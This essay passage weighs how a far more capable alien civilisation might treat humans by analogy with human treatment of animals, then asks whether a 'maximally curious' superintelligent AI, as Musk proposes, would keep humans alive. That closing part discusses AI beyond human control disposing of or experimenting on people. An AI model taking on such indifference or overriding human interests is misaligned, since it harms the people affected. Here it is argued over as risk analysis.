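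The dispute therefore bears mainly on whether a more capable civilisation would be able to converse with us. It also has some bearing on whether that civilisation would be interested in us, because if people can keep producing new explanations without limit, one of ours might be new to it. The dispute has very little to do with whether the civilisation would show restraint, since it could explain its physics to us and still take our planet. If Rees were right, it would not necessarily ignore us, since primatologists spend their careers on animals that will never learn quantum theory.

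The science writer Michael Chorost takes encouragement from Deutsch. In a post that Centauri Dreams discusses, he hopes that we would do better with alien technology than people without writing would do with Wikipedia on an iPad. Centauri Dreams agrees that we would try, but doubts that we could work out the motives of a civilisation much older than ours. That seems the more serious problem, because predictions about how a civilisation would treat us depend on its motives.

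### Other motives, and a sample of one

People treat animals as they do for fairly specific reasons. They farm cattle because humans evolved to like meat, fear snakes because some snakes kill, keep dogs because they grow fond of them, and travel far to see gorillas because they are curious. Neither a machine nor a creature that lived on sunlight would need to farm cattle for food.

If Lane is right that any civilisation will want survival, resources and information, then fear, hunger and curiosity probably have counterparts in any capable mind. A general counterpart for affection is harder to find. People love puppies partly because big eyes and round heads trigger the feelings that make people look after babies. A mind that never had to raise helpless young might have no such feelings.

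The motives behind our kindest treatment of animals, such as keeping pets, may be the least likely to recur in a more capable civilisation, while those behind road-building and pest control may be fairly common. Some of the worst treatment, such as hunting for fun, would also disappear.

Moral reasoning might lead a more capable civilisation to treat us well even without affection. Ćirković (2022), in *Extraterrestrial intelligence and moral standing*, argues that some extraterrestrials are likely to be morally enhanced, by which he means that they can reason about morality and act consistently on their conclusions. Such beings might be kinder than people, whose affection rarely extends to ants. But their consistency would help us only if they gave our interests some weight; otherwise, they would be dangerous whenever we were in their way.

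All the evidence about how a dominant species treats lesser ones comes from humans. People have dealt with thousands of kinds of animal, but those dealings reveal a lot about people and rather little about how another dominant species would behave. By the same formula as for civilisations that make music, seeing one dominant species ignore creatures like ants raises the estimated share of dominant species that do so only from one in two to two in three.

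Humans do not treat animals consistently. Some Jain monks sweep the ground in front of them to avoid treading on insects, while cooks in central Mexico fry ant larvae in butter. The monks and the cooks have the same kind of brain and are equally far ahead of ants in capability, so the size of that lead cannot explain why they treat insects differently.

In *Ten Thousand Revolutions*, the anthropologist Kathryn Denning (2006) points out that we have no data on alien civilisations. She finds that scientists involved in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence are more likely than social scientists to rely on a single cultural analogy instead of comparing many cultures. Kaku and Tyson do something similar when they treat one common attitude to ants or worms as that of all humans, and then of anyone sufficiently advanced.

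### Predicting and objecting

The comparison also raises the moral question of whether we could reasonably object if someone treated us as we treat animals. For this question, it does not matter if the comparison is bad evidence about alien motives. In 2007, the website AskPhilosophers received a question that originated with the philosopher Richard Rorty: if aliens far more intelligent than humans landed on Earth to eat us, what could we say to stop them that would not also protect cattle? Fosl (2007) began his reply by disclosing that he thinks people should not eat beef.

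If human flesh were poisonous to every alien in the Galaxy, nobody would expect them to eat us, but Rorty's question would be just as hard. The aliens are useful because they put us in the position that animals are in with us. The philosopher Peter Singer explains in Nautilus that he uses the film *E.T.* with students because our interest in using animals, especially as food, is likely to bias our thinking about them. Philosophy Now's *Why An Alien Invasion Is No Argument For Animal Rights* describes the imagined invasion as an effective rhetorical tactic that gets people to picture being the animals they exploit.

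There is also an argument behind the tactic. The blogger KBJ (2009), in *Moral Vegetarianism, Part 10 of 13*, reduces it to three statements that cannot all be true:

1. No morally relevant difference makes it acceptable for people to eat animals without also making it acceptable for superior aliens to eat people.
2. It is wrong for superior aliens to eat people.
3. It is not wrong for people to eat animals.

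John Harris, who used the example of the aliens to argue against eating meat, rejects the third statement. A critic named Martin rejects the first. Martin argues that most humans are persons, and presumably the aliens are too, but most animals probably are not. If persons have a right to life because they are persons, then aliens may not eat us, however superior they are, and we may still eat most animals. KBJ asks whether anybody rejects the second statement.

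In *Constraints and Animals*, an excerpt from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick observes that arguments from consistency reveal a conflict between views without showing which one to change. He imagines a man who likes to swing a baseball bat, but the only place he can do it is where the bat would hit a cow's head. If the man cannot find a principle that allows killing a cow for dinner but not for exercise, he may give up meat, or he may decide that killing the cow for exercise is acceptable too.

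Later in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick distinguishes three moral statuses. Nobody may sacrifice a being of the highest status for anyone else. A being of middle status has the same protection against its equals, but beings above it may sacrifice it for their own sake. A being of the lowest status has no protection even against its equals. People usually assume that they have the highest status, but Nozick asks whether we might have only the middle one, with beings from another galaxy above us. We cannot tell from what we owe one another, because that would be the same in either case.

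Martin's answer has a better defence than confidence in our own importance. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel notes that we do not give more moral weight to people who are more rational or who feel more joy and suffering. This suggests a threshold above which everybody counts equally. If so, a cleverer alien would be our equal in moral standing. A contributor to AskPhilosophers reaches the same conclusion from Kant's ethics, in which moral standing depends on whether a being can guide its actions by moral reflection, not on how well it does so.

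The aliens might put the threshold somewhere else. Schwitzgebel considers the possibility that they have some morally important capacity that we lack and cannot imagine, just as a sea turtle cannot imagine following an ethical norm. They could tell us that this capacity is what counts and that we would never understand why. If Deutsch is right, they ought to be able to explain it, and we could then judge whether it was a reason or an excuse. If Rees is right, they might not be able to explain it to us.

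Milburn (2017), in *Robert Nozick on nonhuman animals*, explains that Nozick proposed that people are set apart by their ability to form an overall conception of their lives and live by it. Nozick linked this ability to the meaning of life, and thought our lives would have no meaning if we were merely food for aliens. In a later review, he suggested instead that members of any species may give extra weight to their fellow members. This would be a weak defence against aliens who wanted to eat us, because it would also permit them to favour their own species.

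Loyalty to our own species might still give *us* a reason to resist. The philosopher Bernard Williams, quoted in Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), thought it a mistake to want to justify humanity "before a higher court". He disliked plenty about human beings, but not their sense of belonging together as a species. People who agree with Williams can fight the aliens without first winning the argument, but they should not expect the aliens to find their loyalty persuasive.

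### A Troog changes its mind

A good argument might not protect us even if the aliens accepted it. The short story *The Limits of Trooghaft* (Stewart, 1972) describes an Earth ruled by aliens called Troogs, who breed people as pets, meat, hunting hounds and game. One of the game, a young man known as Blake, reads in a ruined library, where a Troog begins leaving him typed messages. The Troog has looked closely at a butcher's display for the first time and felt disgust, and it now asks why a complex life, however lowly, should end for one meal.

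Blake trusts it and stays in the city for the hunting season. His partner Janine disappears. The Troog then confesses that its friends arrived with a captured woman and boiled her slowly, as humans sometimes do with lobsters. The smell tempted it to try a piece. It now reasons that nobody would bother to feed humans if Troogs didn't eat them, and that humans do at least live for a season. As Blake turns from the typewriter, three hounds come for him.

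The story would make a bad forecast, because Stewart gives the aliens human motives. The Troogs never ate flesh before they came to Earth, and picked up the habit by reading human minds. The story works much better as a moral argument, because people defend farming with the Troogs' excuse that their victims would otherwise never have lived. Nozick tests that excuse by imagining a couple who have already had as many children as the law allows. They propose to have one more and eat it at the age of three (or 23), giving the same excuse. Nozick replies that people have claims once they exist, even against parents who created them in order to violate those claims. He gives animals less weight than people, but thinks that they too may have claims once they exist. Someone who rejects the excuse from a Troog therefore needs a different defence of farming, such as Martin's.

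The statistician I. J. Good drew a rule of conduct from the same reversal of roles. Vinge paraphrases this "Meta-Golden Rule" as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He calls the idea wonderful and paradoxical, and reports that most of his friends do not believe it because its benefit is so hard to state. Following the ordinary golden rule often benefits people because a neighbour can return a favour. Under Good's rule, the inferiors may have no way to return the kindness, so any reward has to come from a superior who knows what happened and cares.

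Even a small chance of a reward could be enough. A superintelligence that left a gap for the Earth in its solar collectors, as in Yudkowsky's example, would give up only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. If it feared losing everything to somebody stronger, the gap would be worth leaving as long as it raised the chance of mercy by more than that fraction. But the superintelligence might think the stronger party just as likely to punish waste, and if it were certain that nobody was stronger, it would have no such reason to leave the gap. Good's rule is therefore unreliable as a prediction, but people can still accept it as a moral rule, even if they doubt that any superior will ever reward them for it.

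### Human societies as the source

In 1751 the philosopher David Hume imagined creatures that could reason but were too weak to make us feel their resentment. He thought that we ought to treat them gently, but that justice would not restrain us. He thought animals were in this position, and remarked that Europeans had been tempted to think the same of American Indians. In *Why Not Noah's Ark?*, the political theorist Brian Barry suggests reading Hume for a moment as describing when moral constraints actually work, rather than what justice requires. Barry thinks the theory then explains a great deal, including how victorious armies behaved, how European settlers nearly exterminated native peoples in North America and Australia, and how people treat animals.

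Barry's examples suggest using contact between human societies of unequal power as the source for the analogy instead. It resembles the target in ways that ants do not, since both sides have language and morality, both can explain things, and the stronger side is ahead mainly in technology, as in Freitas's "11/0" contact. But the two sides do not differ in intelligence, and they share a biology, which species from different planets probably would not. Europeans wanted American land partly because their own crops and cattle would live on it, and their diseases spread because both peoples had the same kind of body. A visitor from another star would be unlikely to bring us a disease like smallpox, and a machine would not catch one.

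The facts of the human cases also need checking. Denning (2010), in *The History of Contact on Earth*, asks whether such episodes are useful data or just rhetorical illustrations, and promises to look at the myths about the meeting of the Aztecs and the Spanish. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with only about 500 soldiers, and at first he could talk to the Aztecs only through two interpreters, one of them an indigenous woman, Malintzin, who translated between Nahuatl and Maya. Tens of thousands of indigenous allies fought beside the Spaniards at the siege of the Aztec capital two years later, after smallpox had already killed many of its people. The popular version, in which a few hundred Spaniards with steel and horses bring down an empire, leaves out much of this. Unlike people building a road where ants live, the Spaniards needed help from those they are supposed to have outclassed.

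The comparisons with ants and with Mexico lead to very different predictions. We don't converse with ants, take little interest in them, and harm them mostly by accident. In Mexico the two sides talked a great deal, and intense interest was the reason for much of the harm. Choosing between the comparisons means deciding which features matter. *Encountering extraterrestrial intelligence* (Harrison, 2015) reports the historian Steven Dick's warning that such comparisons offer both "promise and perils", depending on how closely they match the event. Familiarity is a poor guide to which comparison fits. In *Imagination Series*, Zimmer, who studies stories of first contact, attributes the recurring figure of Columbus to the limits of our historical imagination.

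Ball argued that a clash like the one in Mexico requires two cultures able to exchange ideas, and he doubted that the Galaxy held any civilisation close enough to ours in development. If he is right, such a clash is unlikely to happen to us. If civilisations last ten million years, as Sagan's figures imply, and a lead of up to 5,000 years counts as close enough, only about one in 2,000 would qualify. Ball also cited the principle of competitive exclusion in biology, which predicts that species can destroy one another when they compete directly for the same resources.

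That makes Ball's case reassuring about our culture but less so about our planet, because two parties can want the same resource even when their levels of development are very different. Farmers, for example, have taken a great deal of land from elephants.

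## The attitudes the comparison allows, from indifference to predation

People set up reserves for elephants, shoot them for ivory, train them to haul logs and pay to photograph them. If a more capable civilisation relates to us as we relate to animals, it could treat us in just as many ways. We can therefore predict very little from the comparison until we know why people adopt one attitude rather than another.

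### From the roadside anthill to the family dog

People ignore an animal when it is no use to them and not in their way. Kaku expects visitors from a more capable civilisation to treat humans the same way. Such indifference does ants little harm until somebody wants the ground they live on.

Stephen Hawking gave an example of indifference in his answers to Reddit users, which Tegmark (2015) reprinted in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. Someone in charge of a green hydroelectric project will let the reservoir flood an anthill without wishing the ants any harm. Hawking was talking about AI, not aliens: "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." He expected a very intelligent AI to acquire resources whatever its goals were, and some of those resources might be ours.

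Hawking's engineer knows about the anthill, so its destruction is not an accident, though writers often call it one. In the version that the physicist Max Tegmark tells in Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, the engineer discovers the anthill just before turning on the water, and could still send someone to dig it out. Some destruction really is accidental. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011) point out in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* that people have often wiped out a species before realising it was there. Making ourselves known might protect us from a civilisation that hadn't noticed us, but it wouldn't protect us from one that knew we were there and went ahead anyway.

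People do occasionally stop a dam to protect a small animal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court halted the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee to save the snail darter, a fish about as long as a finger. Congress exempted the dam from the Endangered Species Act a year later and the reservoir filled, but biologists had already moved some of the fish to other rivers, where they survived.

A civilisation that is indifferent to us could become hostile if we made trouble for it, just as people call pest control when wasps nest in their loft. In *When Earthman and Alien Meet*, Clarke (1968) imagined aliens who study us for years without speaking to us, until exasperated people start an "Aliens Go Home!" movement. The movement escalates from rude radio messages to nuclear bombs, and the aliens either leave or deal with the nuisance. Clarke also expected angry protests if harmless visitors settled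 on a frozen moon of Jupiter that no human was using.

Animals that people keep for use may know nothing about the arrangement. Clarke supposed that somebody might collect solar systems as a child collects stamps, and asked: "What do the inhabitants of a beehive know of their keeper?" The keeper provides a hive, takes the honey and sometimes replaces the queen. It is hard to think what a more capable civilisation would take from us. Sagan and his fellow astronomer Iosif Shklovskii, whom Baum and colleagues quote, suggested that we might have a rare talent without knowing it. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane had pointed out to Sagan that people keep sea lions partly because the animals can balance a ball on their noses.

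Freitas quotes the writer Duncan Lunan on two further possibilities. Beings far ahead of us might regard us as intelligent animals and treat us with affection, perhaps encouraging us to learn. This could still be hard on anyone they seized for their own purposes. Or they might see our cities "only as convenient gatherings of protein", as whalers saw schools of whales.

Scientists sometimes interfere with animals and sometimes hide from them. The geographer Jared Diamond, also quoted by Baum and colleagues, warned that aliens might dissect us, stuff us for museums or pickle our skulls, because people have done such things to gorillas and to unfamiliar humans. A birdwatcher in a hide learns more by not disturbing the birds. Baum and colleagues suggest that we might notice passing aliens no more than a sea anemone notices a diver taking a photograph.

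People protect animals for two reasons, which Baum and colleagues call conservationism and preservationism. A conservationist protects a forest because people need it, and may stop when that need ends, while a preservationist protects it because they think it matters in itself.

Fear is another motive. A farmer who finds a snake in the barn may kill it without checking whether it is venomous. The novelist Liu Cixin has imagined a universe in which all civilisations treat one another this way.

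| Attitude | Human example | Who suggests it of advanced beings | Condition that produces it | Ball's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring | Ants on a verge | Kaku | We are no use and not in the way | 5 |
| Destroying as a side effect | Ants in a reservoir | Hawking, of AI | We are in the way, and sparing us costs more than they think we are worth | None |
| Pest control | Wasps in a loft | Clarke | We cause them trouble | None |
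| Keeping for use | Honeybees | Clarke | We produce something worth more than our upkeep | None |
| Eating | Cattle | Lunan | Our bodies are worth the trouble of getting | None |
| Experiment | Laboratory mice | Ball | Interfering teaches them more than watching | 8, 9 |
| Discreet study | Birds seen from a hide | Ball | Interfering would spoil what they want to learn | 6, 7 |
| Protection | Whales since 1986 | Baum and colleagues | They value our continued existence | None directly |
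| Companionship | Dogs | Lunan | They grow fond of us | None |
| Killing out of fear | Snakes | Liu | We might become dangerous | None |

The last column refers to the ten answers Ball gave in 1985 to the question of where everybody is. The first three are that nobody else exists, that the others are primitive, and that they are at about our level, so none of these involves a more capable civilisation. In the fourth, an advanced civilisation would like to talk to us but cannot get our attention. In the fifth it is indifferent to us, and in the sixth it studies us discreetly, as mentioned earlier. In the seventh it studies us in more detail, in the eighth it also dabbles in our affairs, and in the ninth we are an experiment in its laboratory. The tenth answer is a god. Ball put the last three outside science because we cannot trust our observations if somebody is interfering with us.

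None of these answers involves a civilisation eating or flooding us. Ball was trying to explain why we are alive and have heard nothing, so he had no reason to list attitudes that would already have killed us. Our survival so far doesn't rule out being killed later by a civilisation with one of those attitudes. Ball thought some combination of answers was most likely, with different civilisations behaving differently.

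The table also leaves out attitudes that have no parallel among animals. Clarke repeats a list by the mathematician Solomon Golomb of what visitors might have to say to us: Help! Buy! Convert! Vacate! Negotiate! Work! Discuss! A short story by Damon Knight adds "Serve!", meaning as food. People make animals work and vacate, but they don't try to convert them or sell them anything. Visitors might try both with us, because we have language.

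### How people treat animals now

People slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses United Nations data. That is about eleven for every person on Earth and 1.85 per cent more than the year before. Most were chickens. The total excludes fish, which the United Nations counts by weight.

Greenspoon and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as people and their domestic mammals combined. People and domestic mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. Wild mammals have fallen to about 60 million tonnes, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science, where the researchers work. Our World in Data puts livestock and pets at 59 per cent of the weight of all mammals, humans at more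 than a third and wild mammals at 5 per cent.

Humans keep many animals as pets. Domestic dogs weigh about 20 million tonnes in total, nearly as much as all wild land mammals, and domestic cats weigh almost twice as much as all African savanna elephants, according to Butler Nature's *For every kilogram of wild land mammal, there are over 50 kilograms* (2024). If the average dog weighs 20 kilograms, there are about a billion dogs, though many live on the street and are not pets. Governments and local communities also protect about 17 per cent of the world's land and inland waters.

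Which of these attitudes is typical depends on whether animals are counted by weight or by number. Livestock and pet mammals together weigh about twelve times as much as wild mammals, so by weight, most mammals are kept by people. By number, far more animals are ignored. The Earth has roughly 20 quadrillion ants, or more than 200,000 for every land animal that people slaughter in a year, and most of them never come near a person. The indifference suggested by the comparison with ants is therefore very common towards insects but much rarer towards large animals, which are more often useful to people or in their way.

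### Who counts, and what counts

Baum and colleagues sorted possible encounters by their effect on us. The beneficial class includes merely detecting aliens, getting scientific or practical help from them, and defeating hostile ones, which would let us take their technology apart. The neutral class includes aliens we never notice and aliens who bore *us*. We might pick up a planet's old television programmes and military messages, find nothing we could use and lose interest. If the Galaxy turned out to be full of such planets, most would be a low priority for a reply. (Kaku's argument works just as well in this direction.)

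In the harmful class, aliens may hurt us on purpose or without meaning to. Even a kind civilisation might bring a disease, release self-copying probes that it cannot control, or demoralise us by being so far ahead. The harmful class has the most scenarios, but Baum and colleagues give no probabilities and warn that the number of scenarios does not make harm likely.

A civilisation might harm us deliberately for selfish or universalist reasons. A selfish civilisation values things such as life and welfare only in its own members. It might eat us, enslave us, convert us to its religion or use us for entertainment. A universalist civilisation values something, such as life or happiness, equally wherever it occurs. It might still destroy us if it decided that our resources would support more life or happiness without us. It might also do so to protect others, if it saw us expanding quickly and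 damaging our own planet. Some people already argue on similar grounds that the Earth would be better off without humans.

A civilisation that valued civilisations as such would normally want to keep ours, unless it could make better use of our resources. Most crops store around 1 per cent of the sunlight that falls on them, while an ordinary solar panel turns about 20 per cent into electricity, so a civilisation that could run minds on electricity might fit many civilisations into the space ours takes up. Baum and colleagues think it very unlikely that such a civilisation could use our resources better, because humanity is so efficiently tuned to its environment, but the solar panel figures make this doubtful. We would be safer if it valued the variety of civilisations, since ours is presumably the only one of its kind.

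Baum and colleagues conclude that aliens are less likely to destroy us because they lack resources than for ethical reasons or by mistake. They reason that if exponential expansion through the Galaxy could last, we would probably have seen it by now, so surviving civilisations are more likely to use resources sustainably. But the fact that we haven't seen such expansion is weaker evidence than this reasoning suggests, because we would also see none if there were no other civilisations, and if expanders had used up the Earth long ago, nobody would be here to notice. Baum and colleagues also allow for a civilisation that expands as fast as it sustainably can, which would probably consume the Earth's resources too.

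Baum and colleagues advise leaving details of human biology out of messages to the stars, in case a recipient uses them to design a weapon. They also advise humanity to avoid looking like a rapidly expanding species. That would mean cutting greenhouse gas emissions, because distant astronomers could see the change in our atmosphere, though they acknowledge that there are better reasons to cut them.

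### Whether it would pay to eat us

Whether aliens could digest us depends partly on the handedness of their molecules. Most amino acids come in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from the left-handed form, so a creature adapted to the right-handed form would get little nourishment from eating us. According to Cockell and Lee's *Interstellar predation* (2002), the eater must have the same handedness as us, need the kinds of molecules we contain and not find them poisonous.

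If chance settled the handedness of life separately on each planet, about half of all aliens using amino acids would have the opposite handedness to ours and be unable to digest us. But Cockell and Lee consider that something in space might have caused the same handedness everywhere, and that aliens may use many of the amino acids found in meteorites. Almost any alien might then be able to eat life from Earth. They add that aliens unable to digest us could still process us, as industry does with cellulose. That is true, but aliens who only wanted raw carbon could get it from an asteroid without resistance.

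The journey is a much bigger problem than digestion. A kilogram of meat contains about 2 kilowatt-hours of food energy, but lifting it clear of the Earth's gravity takes at least 17, and travelling between stars would take even more. People weigh about 400 million tonnes in total. If a stellar civilisation in Freitas's sense digested all of us, the energy would power it for about thirty billionths of a second.

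Visitors who had come for some other reason might still eat us here, as Stewart's Troogs do. They might also want food from Earth as a luxury, like caviar, rather than for its calories. Cockell and Lee suggest that a civilisation that grew all its food in bioreactors might value Earth's life as a "culinary curiosity". Even then, it could take a few cells home and grow the meat there. Clarke thought that nothing on Earth was valuable enough to justify conquering it, because visitors could easily make anything we have for themselves. Only visitors who would not accept food produced elsewhere would need a steady supply from Earth.

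Cockell and Lee also say that the ideal hunting ground is a planet dominated by one or a few species that weigh more than five kilograms, are abundant and are easy to catch, because hunters can then use the same methods everywhere. People and cattle now account for more than 70 per cent of the weight of all mammals, so humans have brought the Earth closer to this ideal, although people may not be easy to catch.

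Smithsonian magazine's *The Science of Aliens, Part 3* warns that spacefaring aliens would probably be at the top of their food chain and might not have overcome a savage past. But a species can be at the top because nothing preys on it, without being a predator itself. Adult elephants have almost no natural predators, and they eat plants.

### Killing out of fear

A civilisation that wants to eat us needs us to be worth eating, but one that fears us may want us dead even if we are worth nothing to it. Fear is the motive in the dark forest hypothesis, named after Liu's 2008 novel. Liu compared the universe to a forest at night, full of armed hunters who move silently and shoot at anything they find. On this view, we hear nothing from other civilisations because the sensible ones are keeping quiet.

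Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, sets out two premises behind the hypothesis. The first, the "suspicion chain", is that no civilisation can be sure of another's intentions, especially when messages take years or centuries to arrive. All civilisations also have to share a finite universe. The second, the "technology explosion", is that a civilisation that looks harmless today may soon overtake you, so if you wait to find out whether it is friendly, you may find out too late.

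Naudé then models this as a simple game. Earth either broadcasts or stays silent. If it broadcasts, an alien civilisation can reply, stay silent or strike. Every outcome scores zero for both sides except a strike, in which Earth loses one point and the aliens gain something for removing a possible threat. The aliens would therefore strike if Earth broadcast, so Earth should stay silent.

The game's scores decide the outcome in advance. They give a reply no value, so the aliens cannot gain any knowledge or trade from us, and they attach no penalty to a strike. Naudé himself mentions a risk that the game leaves out, which is that a strike might reveal where the striker is. If there is a 1 per cent chance that your neighbour will one day destroy you, and a 2 per cent chance that attacking it will expose you to somebody else who will, you are safer leaving it alone. A strike is dangerous to the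 striker if hostile civilisations are common, and if they are rare, the neighbour is probably not hostile. A striker might avoid exposure by disguising the attack, for example by steering a comet towards the target.

The main objection to predation is that a living planet is too conspicuous to hide. Ball expected any civilisation to catalogue the Galaxy's living planets as soon as it could, because we certainly would. The Earth's air has contained plenty of oxygen for at least 500 million years, and light crosses the Galaxy in about 100,000 years, so this sign of life has had time to reach any observer in it. A civilisation that feared a technology explosion could have sterilised the Earth long before humans evolved, but none did.

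A defender of the hypothesis could reply that living planets are too common to shoot at, and that hunters wait for radio signals. Our survival would then be weak evidence against the hypothesis. Broadcasts from 1930 have travelled less than 100 light years, so even an attack at the speed of light could have reached us only from within about 48 light years. But waiting for radio makes little sense if technology really does advance explosively. A hunter 1,000 light years away would hear a signal 1,000 years after we sent it, and its attack would take at least as long to arrive. The attack would hit a civilisation at least 2,000 years more advanced than the one the hunter had heard, which might have spread to other stars and would now know that it had an enemy.

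The hypothesis also conflicts with the comparison to ants. People don't destroy anthills for fear that ants will one day threaten them. A civilisation would fear us only if it thought we might catch up, and then it could not regard us as we regard ants. The hypothesis is therefore most worrying in the case of civilisations with a fairly small lead, or very advanced ones that know how quickly a small civilisation can grow.

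### What decides the attitude

The gap in capability between humans and European rabbits is about the same everywhere, but it does little to determine how humans treat them. People in France eat them, laboratories test chemicals on them, and children in Britain keep them as pets. In Australia, where settlers introduced them, rabbits ate so much pasture that the government released a virus in 1950, which killed perhaps 500 million in two years. In Spain and Portugal, where the species is native, conservationists release rabbits into the wild because the Iberian lynx depends on them for food.

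People's attitude to a less capable species can also improve while the gap in capability grows, as it did with whales. In 1968 Clarke complained that people were exterminating the last blue whales and that only a few eccentrics had any qualms about it, although a blue whale's brain is larger than a man's. The International Whaling Commission's moratorium on industrial hunting took effect in 1986, and the total weight of wild marine mammals then began to recover, according to Nautilus' *Humans Have Upended the World's Balance of Mammals*. People had better ships and sonar in 1986 than in 1968, so their lead over the whales had grown.

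Two things had changed besides technology. Many people had come to care about whales, and hardly anybody still needed whale oil, because petroleum and vegetable oils had replaced it. It is hard to say how much each contributed to the decline in whaling. Norway and Japan still hunt whales.

Together, these cases involve almost everything that seems to decide an attitude. Usefulness explains why the French eat rabbits, and conflict over resources explains the virus. The cost of restraint explains why whaling was easier to give up once whale oil had cheap substitutes, and moral regard explains why some people wanted to give it up before then. Perceived threat hardly applies to rabbits, but it is why people kill many snakes.

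As a rough rule, a more capable civilisation will harm us if the gain in useful materials, room or safety is greater than the trouble of harming us, our value to it unharmed and the weight it gives to our loss combined. An indifferent civilisation gives our loss no weight. If it also has no use for us alive, it will harm us whenever the gain is greater than the trouble.

As a civilisation's lead over us grows, we become less useful to it, less frightening and easier to remove, but sparing us also takes a smaller share of its resources. A civilisation with even a slight regard for us would probably give up the sliver of sunlight in Yudkowsky's example, but one with no regard for us might take it even for so small a gain. So the further ahead a civilisation is, the more our fate depends on whether it cares about us at all, rather than how much.

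## Would a more capable AI keep humans because they are interesting?

Elon Musk thinks a more capable AI would care about us if it were curious enough. In July 2023 he said that his new company, xAI, would build an AI that tried to understand the universe. Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*, quotes him as saying that a "maximally curious" AI would probably be the safest kind, because to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity." Musk thought all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the Solar System combined were probably less interesting than we are. Kaku agrees with Musk that a lot depends on whether we are interesting, but he thinks we are boring.

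Musk gave a fuller version in 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He expects AI to become so much more intelligent than people that we could not control it, so he wants to give it a goal that would lead it to keep us. He argued that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would be curious about everything in it, including where humanity will go. Patel objected that humans are trying to understand the universe too, but they aren't helping chimpanzees spread. Musk replied that people could exterminate chimpanzees but have chosen not to, and have made protected zones for them.

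Patel asked whether a protected zone was the best we could hope for. Musk said that Grok, xAI's model, would care about expanding human civilisation, and that he would make a point of telling it, "that's your daddy." That reminder appeals to loyalty, since people look after an elderly father whether or not he is interesting. It would be unnecessary if curiosity were enough to make Grok care about humans.

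Without the appeal to loyalty, the argument has four steps:

1. The AI wants to find things out.
2. Humans are among the things it most wants to find out about.
3. To find out about humans, it needs living ones.
4. It needs them to be free and numerous.

### What protection has done for chimpanzees

Musk is right that people protect chimpanzees. *Pan troglodytes*, the assessment by Humle, Maisels and colleagues (2016) for the Red List of threatened species, reports that every country where chimpanzees live forbids killing, capturing or trading them. It also reports that poaching is the greatest threat to most chimpanzees, and that farming, logging, mining and disease kill many more or take their habitat. Humle and colleagues list the species as endangered and suspect that its numbers will fall by more than half between 1975 and 2050.

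*Concerted conservation actions to support chimpanzee cultures* puts the present chimpanzee population at fewer than 460,000, down from one to two million historically. The same proportional fall in humans would mean four to six billion fewer people. The western subspecies has declined even more steeply. Its population fell by 80 per cent between 1990 and 2014, or about 6.5 per cent a year, to an estimated 52,800, according to *Illegal Hunting and Chimpanzee Distribution in the Seringbara Region*. National protected areas cover only 17 per cent of its range.

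People stayed interested in chimpanzees during this decline. Jane Goodall began watching them at Gombe, in what is now Tanzania, in 1960, and soon saw them making tools. Scientists have since followed several groups for decades. Others kept chimpanzees in laboratories and infected them with hepatitis and HIV, because an animal so similar to us could show how those infections might progress in people. The US National Institutes of Health ended its support for such experiments only in 2015.

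Before he founded xAI, Musk used the same animals as a warning. In Axios' *Elon Musk*, he says that when humans became much smarter than other primates, they pushed them all "into a very small habitat." That account is closer to what happened than his answer to Patel is.

The example doesn't count entirely against Musk's argument. Humle and colleagues found that numbers were fairly stable in some places, including protected forests in Uganda and a national park in Rwanda. Elsewhere, most of the harm comes from people pursuing other interests. Miners and loggers buy the meat, farmers want the land, and hunters travel on roads that logging companies built. A primatologist in California can do very little about this. A single AI in charge of the whole planet wouldn't have to protect us from anyone else, but its own other goals could lead it to harm us. If there were many powerful AIs, the curious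 ones would have to protect us from the rest.

### Being worth studying and being worth keeping

Scott Alexander replied to Musk within days in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He pointed out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their curiosity rarely benefits the flies. He wrote that a curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might also keep people in tanks and poke them, or dissect a few thousand, work out the basic principles and run simulations from then on.

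Which of these an AI would do depends on what it wanted to know.

| What the AI wants to know | Does it need living people? | Free people? | Billions of them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the human body works | For a while | No | No |
| What people have done and made so far | No, if it has good records | No | No |
| How people react to a given situation | Yes, unless simulations are good enough | Usually not | No |
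| What humanity will do next if left to itself | Yes | Yes | Yes, to begin with |

Musk's question about where humanity will go belongs in the last row. In the other rows, the argument fails at step 3 or step 4, even if we are the most interesting thing the AI has found.

An AI that found humans interesting might not need to keep all eight billion of them. If half of all people would answer yes to some question, a random sample of 1,000 would usually give the right figure to within about 3 percentage points, and a sample of a million to within a tenth of a point. Asking all eight billion would remove only that last tenth of a point of error. Studying stock markets or world wars would take more than a million people, though perhaps not eight billion.

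Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss this possibility in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suggest that an AI that valued its own history might preserve our brains "in amber", or keep a file describing how our atoms used to be arranged. Such records would take up very little room. Nobody knows how much data is needed to describe one brain, but if a million gigabytes were enough, descriptions of eight billion brains would fit into about 40 tonnes of DNA at a density that researchers have already achieved, compared with about 400 million tonnes for the living people themselves.

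A record would be enough for the second row of the table, and a record detailed enough to run as a simulation might be enough for the third. A simulation would not be enough for the fourth, because it would soon drift away from the history that real people would have had. That drift would not matter to an AI that wanted to know what people *tend* to do, since one plausible history would be about as useful to it as another. Only an AI that cared about what actually happens to humanity would need humanity to survive.

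Yudkowsky and Soares describe the most plausible way they know of for humanity to live on after such an AI. In their story, the AI spreads through space, meets another civilisation and sells it a copy of these records, and the buyers run digital humans for their own purposes. Although the original people are still dead, somebody more capable does find us interesting.

### How long the interest would last

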